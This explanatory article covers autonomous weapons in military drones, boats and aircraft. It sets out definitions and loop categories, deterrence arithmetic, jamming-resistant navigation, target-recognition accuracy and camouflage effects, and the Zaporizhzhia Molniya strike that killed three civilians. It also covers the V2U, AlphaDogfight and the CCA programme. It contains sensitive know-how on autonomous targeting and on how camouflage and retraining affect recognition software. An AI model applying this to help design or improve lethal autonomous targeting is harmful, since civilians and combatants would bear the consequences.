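# Deterrence and lethal autonomy in military vehicles

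## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what deterrence means

Armed uncrewed vehicles are aircraft (commonly called drones), boats, submarines and ground vehicles that have no one aboard and either carry a weapon or are themselves the weapon. For most of their history, a person has controlled each one remotely by radio or satellite link. Armed forces are now giving parts of that work to software, which can steer the vehicle, recognise objects in camera images and, in some models, select and attack targets. Governments that buy these vehicles often cite deterrence as a reason, since a rival who expects failure or heavy losses may decide not to attack. Critics say the vehicles weaken human control over killing and could start or widen a war.

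People on both sides of that argument use its central terms loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. "Deterrence" has a more settled meaning, but people often use it as a polite word for military strength.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. In the ICRC's description, sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile,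 the set of sensor features that marks a target. A profile could be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Because a profile describes a type of object, the person who activates the weapon does not know which specific object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

The US Defense Department's policy on developing, approving and using autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting means identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging means attacking. The wording has barely changed since the directive's first version of November 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's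 *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), but the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

Both definitions depend mainly on whether a person or a machine picks the target after activation. Neither requires AI, and both include weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The directive's glossary classes supervised weapons as autonomous, although the Congressional Research Service equates the directive's autonomous weapons with machines that have no human "in the loop" and treats supervised weapons as a separate category.

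The definitions differ on some borderline cases, such as mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons and the directive does not cover. Weapons used against groups of targets are harder to classify. The directive contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, so a munition sent against a column that a scout aircraft has just photographed is semi-autonomous. The same munition is autonomous if it is sent against any tank of a given model within ten kilometres, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

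Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that falls between the two. A swarm of drones is launched at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one as members of the original group. The ICRC has no category for groups, and a weapon that picks among scattered tanks by their shape seems very close to meeting its definition of an autonomous weapon.

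### One drone under four arrangements

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. Suppose an army launches one over a road that enemy tanks use, and the manufacturer offers four versions with the same airframe, camera and warhead.

In the remotely piloted version, a soldier watches the video, spots a tank and steers the drone into it. Software does little more than keep the drone level. If jamming cuts the radio link, the attack probably fails.

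In the version with human approval, the drone flies its own search pattern. Its software marks a tank in the picture and sends the image to the soldier, and the drone attacks only after the soldier authorises it. The drone may then steer itself through the last part of the flight, which engineers call terminal guidance. It can do this even if the link is lost, since the soldier has already chosen the target. Many writers call this "human in the loop", and it roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

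Under human supervision, usually called "human on the loop", the weapon attacks by default. The software finds the tank, warns the soldier that it will attack in, say, ten seconds, and does so unless the soldier presses a button to abort. A soldier who looks away, or who has eight other drones to watch, in effect allows the attack.

In the version with no later human decision, the soldier loads a target profile for tanks, draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches the drone. It may hit a tank twenty minutes later or find nothing. Writers call this "human out of the loop", but the ICRC insists in the first edition of its paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), that a human always makes the decision to launch. The soldier here has chosen an area and a type of object, but has never seen any tank the drone destroys.

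Under both definitions, the supervised drone and the drone with no later human decision are autonomous weapons, but the remotely piloted drone and the one that waits for approval are not.

The four versions could look identical from outside, and a single product can fit more than one category. Just Security describes the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the US company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on each attack, which is human approval. Classifying a weapon therefore requires knowing both its technical capabilities and the rules under which its owner operates it, and outsiders seldom know those rules. A 2021 UN report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys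 and retreating fighters in Libya with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its strike missions. The report alone is not enough to establish who is right.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop vocabulary suited simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. That seems fair for a network in which dozens of vehicles and planning tools share the work. But for one drone and one attack, the terms still mark a practical difference. If the person does nothing, the attack does not happen under human approval but goes ahead under human supervision.

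### Why AI is neither required nor enough

In everyday speech, "autonomous weapon" means an AI weapon. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace confusion about the term to three different uses of the word "autonomy": for the relation between the machine and its human controller, for the complexity of the machine, and for the kind of task it performs. These vary independently. A mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches and work without a person once set, but they perform different tasks. In remarks that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the same year (CNAS (2015)), Scharre made the point that an autonomous weapon need not be very intelligent, using the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays chess on its own but is not self-aware.

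An autonomous weapon does not have to use machine learning. The ICRC counts some air defence systems as autonomous weapons, yet these generally run on simple software that follows fixed rules, such as firing at anything that approaches a ship above a certain speed on a course that will hit it.

A weapon can use advanced AI without being autonomous. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, for example, a drone might use a neural network to find its way by comparing the ground below with a stored map. It is not an autonomous weapon if a person still chooses what it attacks. According to the ICRC, neither navigation nor locking on to a target that someone has already defined makes a weapon autonomous by itself. AI that only proposes targets to headquarters staff, like the targeting tools described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, raises related questions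 about human judgment but is not vehicle autonomy.

AI still matters a great deal because it widens the range of things that can serve as a target profile. A pressure plate detects weight, and a radar receiver detects radar. Software trained on images may be able to pick out a tank among lorries, which makes autonomous attack conceivable in places where civilians live and drive. AI also makes mistakes harder to foresee, which is the ICRC's main objection to complex AI in these weapons.

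### Autonomous weapons before modern AI

Mines are the crudest autonomous weapons. A typical mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it or something pulls a wire, so a child fits its target profile as well as a soldier does. Armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, and the ICRC calls the humanitarian consequences unacceptable. States responded with treaties that restrict mines, and later with one that prohibits anti-personnel mines.

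Ship defences were developed because an anti-ship missile can leave a crew too little time to identify it, discuss it and fire. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, the Phalanx weapon gives Royal Navy ships short-range protection against such missiles, and British forces have relied on air defences of this general type for decades. Scharre and Horowitz found that by 2015 at least 30 countries had defences with supervised autonomous modes to protect bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for a human response. These weapons have drawn much less protest than mines. A person can usually interrupt them, and few civilian objects behave like a missile on its final approach.

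Some weapons take the same idea further by going out to search for targets. During the Cold War, the US Navy briefly fielded an anti-ship missile called TASM. Crews launched it over the horizon towards places where Soviet ships might be, and it flew a search pattern and attacked if it detected a ship's radar signature. FORCE's *Unmanned and Intelligent*, drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, describes it as the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The navy withdrew it in the 1990s. An ordinary homing missile also finishes its flight alone, but its crew has normally chosen a ship beforehand, while TASM's crew could only guess where ships might be. The directive counts homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

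Israel built the Harpy, a loitering munition that waits over an area until it detects an enemy air-defence radar and then dives on it. FORCE dates its deployment to the late 1980s and Just Security to the early 1990s. Writers often describe it as an autonomous weapon. By contrast, *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability* notes that operators of many later loitering munitions, at least as manufacturers and armed forces present them, must authorise each strike and can call it off. So human control has not steadily decreased as these weapons developed. One likely reason is that a military radar emits a distinctive signal, while a vehicle on a road has to be told apart from everything else on the road.

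Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships, in places with few or no civilians. The ICRC sees military interest moving beyond those limits, towards more types of target and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions.

This history also explains a disagreement about how broad the definition should be. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz argued that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, did not yet exist. They thought a definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because it would miss what was new. The ICRC's definition covers mines, ship guns and some loitering munitions. For legal purposes the ICRC has the stronger case, since the user does not know the particular target whether a pressure plate or a neural network triggers the strike. But its definition puts a gun for shooting down missiles, which hardly anyone wants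 to ban, in the same category as a drone that hunts people, and this is part of what states dispute in the UN treaty talks.

### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means persuading a would-be attacker that an attack is not worth making. Unlike defence, it depends on influencing the attacker's decision. A hidden minefield, for example, may defend a beach well without deterring attackers who do not know it is there.

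Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses. An island state attempts this when it keeps thousands of armed drones and uncrewed boats ready to sink landing ships. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm in return, such as burning the attacker's refineries with long-range drones. That harm need not stop the attack and may fall far from the battlefield. The same drone can serve either purpose, depending on where its owner threatens to send it.

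A simple sum shows how the two work. Let V be the value of the prize to the attacker, p the chance of winning it, C the cost of the fighting, q the chance that the defender retaliates and H the harm that retaliation would do. If leaving things as they are counts as zero, attacking looks worthwhile when

pV − C − qH > 0.

In an invented example, an attacker has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, expects losses of 30 and faces no retaliation. The expected net gain is 80 − 30 = 50, so the attacker goes ahead. A denial force that cuts the chance of success to 40 percent and raises the losses to 50 brings the net gain down to 40 − 50 = −10. A punishment force can do the same without changing the battlefield. If it creates a 60 percent chance of retaliation that would do 100 in harm, the net gain is 80 − 30 − 60 = −10. No government decides on war by such arithmetic alone, but the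 example shows what each kind of deterrence has to change.

A deterrent threat needs capability behind it. Drones that crash when jammed do not lower p once the fighting begins, and a rival who has tested the same jamming may know this. The threat also needs credibility, which is the attacker's belief that the defender would use the force. Threats of denial are usually more credible than threats of punishment, because troops under attack can be expected to shoot at the invader. Punishment requires a new decision after the damage is done, and it risks another blow in reply. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 20 percent instead of 60, the sum rises to 30 and the threat fails, even if the defender fully intended to retaliate.

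Every quantity in the sum is the attacker's estimate, so perception matters as much as hardware. A bluff can deter for a while, and an overconfident leader can dismiss a force that would have won. Autonomy makes estimating harder, because a rival can count the drones on an airfield from a satellite photograph but cannot see how well their software recognises a ship or whether they will wait for a person's approval before they strike. A defender who wants a rival to believe in those abilities has to demonstrate them, which also helps the rival prepare countermeasures.

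Successful deterrence is also hard to observe. When no attack comes, the drones may have deterred the rival, or the rival may never have intended to attack, and outsiders rarely have the records needed to determine which.

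## How an armed drone finds its way and selects a target

A drone that attacks without a pilot has to work out where it is, find objects in its camera image, label them, pick one and steer into it. Each step uses the output of the one before, so mistakes carry forward. If the drone has drifted over the wrong town, for example, software that recognises tanks perfectly will not correct that error.

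### Why jamming moves the work on board

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, and near the jammer that noise is stronger than the operator's distant signal. Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break the link. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats the link as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed vehicles share. The link is often most vulnerable in the last few seconds of an attack, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes closest to any jammer protecting the target.

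Satellite navigation has a similar problem. Its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out, and a transmitter that imitates them can give the drone a false position.

One way to protect a drone from radio jamming is to control it through a long fibre-optic cable. But the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosive load and the time in the air, as Bondar (2026) notes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The other way is to have a computer on the drone do the pilot's tasks. Russia and Ukraine could also use AI to depend less on human operators, according to Stepanenko (2025) in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to notice, because many warning devices work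 by detecting radio signals. But with no link at all, nobody can call the drone off after launch.

### Position without satellites

The drone starts from a known launch point. Motion sensors measure each change in its speed and direction, and software adds up these changes to estimate its position. The errors add up as well. If the measured acceleration is too high by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, puts the estimate 1,800 metres out after ten minutes if nothing corrects it.

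A drone usually corrects this drift by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored pictures of the terrain. The best match gives it a new position, and the drift starts again from there. Ukraine's military intelligence service, the GUR, thinks the V2U, a Russian attack drone, probably navigates this way, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

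Matching works badly over water, snow and large uniform fields, in fog or darkness, and where shelling has changed the landscape since the pictures were taken. If the software finds no match, it can continue with its old estimate. A false match is worse because the wrong position looks as reliable as a correct one. Such errors also affect control, because if a soldier confines a drone to a box on a map, the limit holds only while the drone's estimate of its own position is roughly correct.

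### Recognising objects

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, divides target recognition into *detection*, which locates the parts of an image that may contain a target, and *classification*, which assigns each of those parts a category. The same division applies to cameras, although many camera systems do both in a single pass. A camera system takes in a video frame and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a score between 0 and 1.

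The software is usually a neural network that developers have trained on many labelled pictures. A high score means only that part of the image resembles the pictures labelled "tank", whether the object is a working tank, a burnt-out wreck or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. Developers also set a threshold, and only boxes that score above it count as matches to the target profile. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the real tanks but also marks more tractors as tanks.

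The first difficulty is distance, since a faraway tank may cover only a few dozen pixels. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The researchers came from the Dutch institute TNO and several European institutes and arms companies. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, without telling a tank from a car. They were scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws fewer false boxes and places its boxes accurately. No detector reached 10 percent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air. Some passed 60 percent for people who covered more than 96 by 96 pixels.

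Those low scores probably understate what an army can achieve. None of the detectors had trained on military footage, and the scoring penalised boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, an omission that would hardly matter in an attack. On a more lenient version of the measure, further training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 percent. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Such images are scarce and often secret, so countries at war, which collect them every day, have an advantage.

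Weather makes recognition harder, though the published measurements are patchy. The footage from France and Norway included rain and snow, but all the aerial videos came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effects of weather and viewpoint. *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) isolates weather better. It added artificial rain and fog to drone pictures and measured how well software could match the same vehicle from one picture to another. Both made matching worse, rain nearly always more than fog. Real weather may have different effects, since it also wets the lens and shakes the drone. Weather also makes it harder for defenders to spot drones. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), developers have built and tested most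 camera systems for this purpose in clear air.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, to 54.1, because they break up a vehicle's outline. Special camouflage material that changes the surface but leaves the shape visible lowered it much less, to 75.4.

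The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. This brought the overall score back up to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss without any new photographs. Camouflage may therefore work less well a month later, once the other side has retrained its software. According to Bondar, the Russian drone maker Kronshtadt already advertises a system for retraining recognition software on pictures from a unit's own drones. But the camouflage test used close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to see but their types were hard to tell apart. A drone high above a wood may not detect the vehicle at all.

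Neither test on military vehicles included decoys, such as inflatable tanks. A decoy has the opposite effect to camouflage, because it makes the detector confidently identify a target where there is none. A detector that has learned to recognise tanks from very few clues, so that it can find them under branches and nets, could plausibly be easier to fool with a decoy, but that needs testing.

### Why most alarms can be false

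Detection scores are a poor guide to how often an attack would hit a real target, because that also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose a drone's software examines 1,000 objects, 20 of them real targets, and flags 95 percent of the targets and 5 percent of everything else. It would flag 19 targets and 49 other objects, so only about 28 percent of the flagged objects would be real targets.

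Suppose a drone's software correctly classifies 95 percent of targets and 95 percent of other objects. If it scanned 1,000 objects, 20 of which were targets, it would flag 19 of the targets and 49 of the other objects. Only 19 of the 68 flagged objects would be targets, so a drone that attacked one at random would hit something other than a target nearly three times out of four.

In general, if π is the share of objects that are targets, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

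dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When targets are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. In the example, perfect detection would add only one correct alarm and raise that share to just 29 percent. To make nine in ten alarms correct at the same detection rate, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

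A second check seldom makes its mistakes independently of the first. If it did, and were just as accurate, about 18 correct alarms and 2 or 3 wrong ones would pass it, so 88 percent of the remaining alarms would be right. But a tractor that resembles a tank in one frame will probably resemble a tank in the next, and to every other drone running the same software. A person looking at the image, or a different kind of sensor, can help more, because their mistakes are likely to be different.

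The reliability of a detector's alarms depends as much on its surroundings as on its software. Over a stretch of sea with 20 warships and 20 other vessels, the same detector would flag 19 warships and one other vessel, so 95 percent of its alarms would be right. This is partly why autonomous weapons worked acceptably against missiles and ships long before anyone trusted them to attack targets on a road.

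### From a list of candidates to an impact

After classification, several objects may match the drone's target profile, and one must be chosen. The choice can follow a simple rule, such as taking the object with the highest score, the nearest object, or the first in a fixed order of priority in which an air-defence launcher comes before a lorry. If a person makes or must authorise the choice, the weapon is not autonomous under the definitions given earlier.

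A rule for selecting targets can fail even when every label is correct. The vehicle in the best light may score highest even if it isn't the most important. Several drones following the same rule may all attack the same tank. A drone with a nearly flat battery can choose only among the targets in view of its camera, even if they are all poor ones.

The software then tracks the chosen object by using its position in one frame to look for it in the next, many times a second, while the flight controls keep turning the drone towards it. Smoke or a tree can break the track. If two similar vehicles cross, the track may jump from one to the other, and the drone will then follow the wrong vehicle just as steadily.

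The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, uses terminal guidance that requires little target recognition. In the version that Bondar describes, an operator picks the target and locks on to it. Software then tracks it as a moving patch that stands out from the background, without identifying what it is, and corrects the flight path even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, and all the mass-produced versions have basic functions of this kind. Terminal guidance is therefore common, while software that also chooses the target remains much less so.

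Outsiders find it hard to tell from a video whether a human or software guided a drone. The maker of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, said it hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone, which suggested advanced automatic guidance. Ukrainian specialists who discussed the footage with CSIS thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Investigators usually need the wreckage, and preferably the software, to establish whether a human or the drone chose the target.

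### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 6, 2026

By the summer of 2026, Russia appeared to be flying some Molniyas without an operator. Ukraine says the tests around the southern city of Zaporizhzhia began in May. On July 3, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported mass use of an autonomous version in the region and included a picture released by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist. Ukrainian units said they had shot down several with interceptor drones in late June, according to UNIAN's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом*. The units said the Molniyas were hard to detect and that Russia usually launched up to ten, at different times of day.

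On July 6 about six drones flew towards the city, and one came down beside a petrol station, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, reports that Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her and died after reaching hospital.

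The *New York Times* investigated the strike and published its findings in August. According to Meduza's summary, the operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact point of attack. The target was probably the station's propane tanks, since the developers had trained the software to recognise such containers. People therefore chose the place and, through the training, the type of object, while the software was to find an object of that type and steer the drone into it.

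The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station, and Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* says it clipped the wall of a residential block while manoeuvring. The drone seems to have failed at steering, and perhaps not at recognition, since a camera picture can show where a tank is without showing that a wall is in the way. But the software may not have found the tanks yet, or may have mistaken something else for them. No published account includes data from the final seconds that would settle this. The crash is not evidence of autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone can also hit a wall.

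Several findings, some stronger than others, support the claim that the drones were autonomous. Investigators found no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the six drones was transmitting. If both observations are correct, they practically rule out a remote pilot. They do not show that software chose the target, because, as Rzeczpospolita notes, a drone without antennas could be flying a preprogrammed route.

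The investigators also found a small commercial computer, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which is powerful enough to run image recognition. This suggests that the drone may be able to recognize targets, but the computer might be used only for navigation. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile that August.

The strongest finding came from the computer's unencrypted memory. Ukrainian experts said they had read stored terrain images and code that showed which kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a pre-programmed tool that had learned to follow specific objects in virtual reality. If the experts read the code correctly, on-board target selection is by far the best explanation, but nobody outside the Ukrainian investigation has publicly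 confirmed their reading.

The *New York Times* checked part of the story. Its reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each. Neither was the drone that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the pictured device was its product, but says it does not sell the device in Russia and cannot trace every unit that resellers pass on. Retellings of the story differ on where the decisive data came from. Meduza attributes it to the drone that struck the city, while The Insider discusses it together with computers from other wrecks. The difference matters because a drone that has exploded is less likely to yield readable memory than one that has not.

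There are many articles about the strike but few independent sources. Meduza, Rzeczpospolita, The Insider and Glavcom all rely on the *New York Times*, which relied mainly on Ukrainian officers, investigators and experts. Some reports also dropped caveats. In Rzeczpospolita, Bondar says that if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider reports the same judgment without the "if", and the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, has no qualification. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons built with American parts, but it has the wreckage and has not presented autonomous targeting as something only Russia does. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine was testing such systems against fuel depots and military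 equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

The drone very likely had no pilot, and its software was probably meant to choose the final target. It is unknown whether the software had chosen one before the drone hit the wall. Whichever account is correct, there is a legal question about who should answer for the three deaths.

People in Zaporizhzhia are stretching nets over hundreds of kilometres of road to protect against drones. They have also started hanging plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to disguise the outline that the drones' software uses to recognise them. The results with foliage and netting suggest this could work, at least until the developers retrain the software on pictures of propane tanks behind sheets.

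### The V2U and the Kargu-2

The V2U is the other Russian drone for which there is physical evidence of autonomous targeting. It can reportedly search for vehicles, infrastructure and people, using a recognition network on a computer of the same family as the one in Zaporizhzhia. When the GUR described it in June 2025, an operator could also fly it manually over the mobile phone network, and the recovered example carried a Ukrainian SIM card. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted that June and July still had a modem, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The later drones therefore had no control signal to jam. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, defenders had to shoot the drone down or hide from it.

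In the best-known incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked, according to a Ukrainian news report that Bondar cites. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones selected their targets and even made decisions as a group. But the V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a human operator may have been able to intervene in May. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though she says she inferred this from pictures. Later V2Us without a modem are better evidence of target selection, since no operator could have chosen their targets during the flight.

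Bondar's April 2026 study concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". *Defining Autonomy*, which she co-wrote a few months later, states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest. The two statements can be reconciled because the later one refers to a machine that receives only a goal, then plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. The Pentagon and Red Cross definitions of an autonomous weapon require much less. A V2U that has no link to an operator and picks one vehicle out of several meets them, even if a person planned its entire route.

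The evidence is thinner for the Kargu-2 in Libya. The UN panel wrote that the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection, which describes what the weapon could do. The panel published no software or flight records showing that a particular drone had picked a particular target, and it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Its description could be right even if an operator carried out the strikes, as the maker insists, because a drone with an autonomous mode can also be flown by hand, and its wreckage may look the same either way. A V2U built without any modem does not leave this doubt about whether an operator carried out the strike.

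## What armed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles leave to software

A V2U without a modem is unusual in leaving everything after launch to software. With most armed uncrewed vehicles, a person still selects the target and orders the attack, though the vehicle may follow a route, keep its place in a formation or search an area by itself. Under the definitions given earlier, such a vehicle is not an autonomous weapon, however much of the moving and searching it does.

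Armed forces have tended to delegate movement to software first. In August 2025 the US Army set out its requirements for long-range "launched effects", small drones and loitering munitions that soldiers launch from aircraft or from the ground. *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the main requirements included flying a whole mission without an operator, while still allowing one to intervene, and avoiding collisions with other drones. Target-recognition software and swarming were secondary.

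### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The US Air Force is going furthest with software that flies fighter-like aircraft, and much of the groundwork came from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in close-range combat. According to DARPA (2020), on August 20 the winning program, from Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot in a virtual-reality simulator five times in a row.

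The simulation suited software very well. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it from the viewpoint of the team that came second, most of whom worked at Lockheed Martin. Their program received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error, and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. Neither side fired simulated bullets or missiles. An aircraft did damage simply by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

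(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it descended below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An untrained program almost never gets an opponent into the cone, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching useful positions. They trained three separate flying styles, then trained another network to switch between them as the fight changed. In a separate match, their program beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. These results are good evidence that software can learn precise manoeuvring, but the task did not include finding the enemy.

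DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly while a safety pilot sits on board. The programme's manager told DARPA (2023) that early flights showed some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Later in 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Kohler does not report the results of the dogfights,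 so the flights are better evidence that the software can fly safely than that it can win.

The X-62A still lacked much of what a combat aircraft needs. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the gaps. In April 2026 the Air Force closed part of the first gap by feeding live data from an infrared pod to an AI agent, which directed the X-62A to intercept a real aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme that tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. Intercepting one aircraft is much easier than fighting several that are jamming and hiding, but the software now had to work from a sensor instead of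 perfect information.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are jet-powered drones that the Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. They will carry extra missiles and sensors and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. The first batch, Increment 1, has two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. The prototypes are called YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force dropped the Y when it awarded production contracts in June 2026, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

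The YFQ-42A Vengeance began flight tests in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A Fury that October. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, notes that the Vengeance can carry weapons inside its body, which helps keep its radar signature small, while the Fury carries them only under its wings. The Fury was originally designed as a mock enemy for training pilots.

The Air Force buys the "mission autonomy" software, which works out the flying and tactics needed for a task, separately from the aircraft. Every software supplier must follow a set of technical standards that the Air Force owns, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that its program should run on either aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may supply software over the next six years. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace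 and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

This arrangement lets the Air Force improve its drones without building new ones. It also makes it hard to tell from the airframe how autonomous an aircraft is. Two Furies with identical airframes could have different software, and an update could change which jobs they do by themselves.

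### How a fighter pilot assigns tasks

A fighter pilot is too busy to fly a drone by hand as well, so the pilot gives it a task, such as patrolling an area, and its software works out the turns, speeds and altitudes. The Air Force and its suppliers first tried this with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot controlled one through a tablet and a data link (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*).

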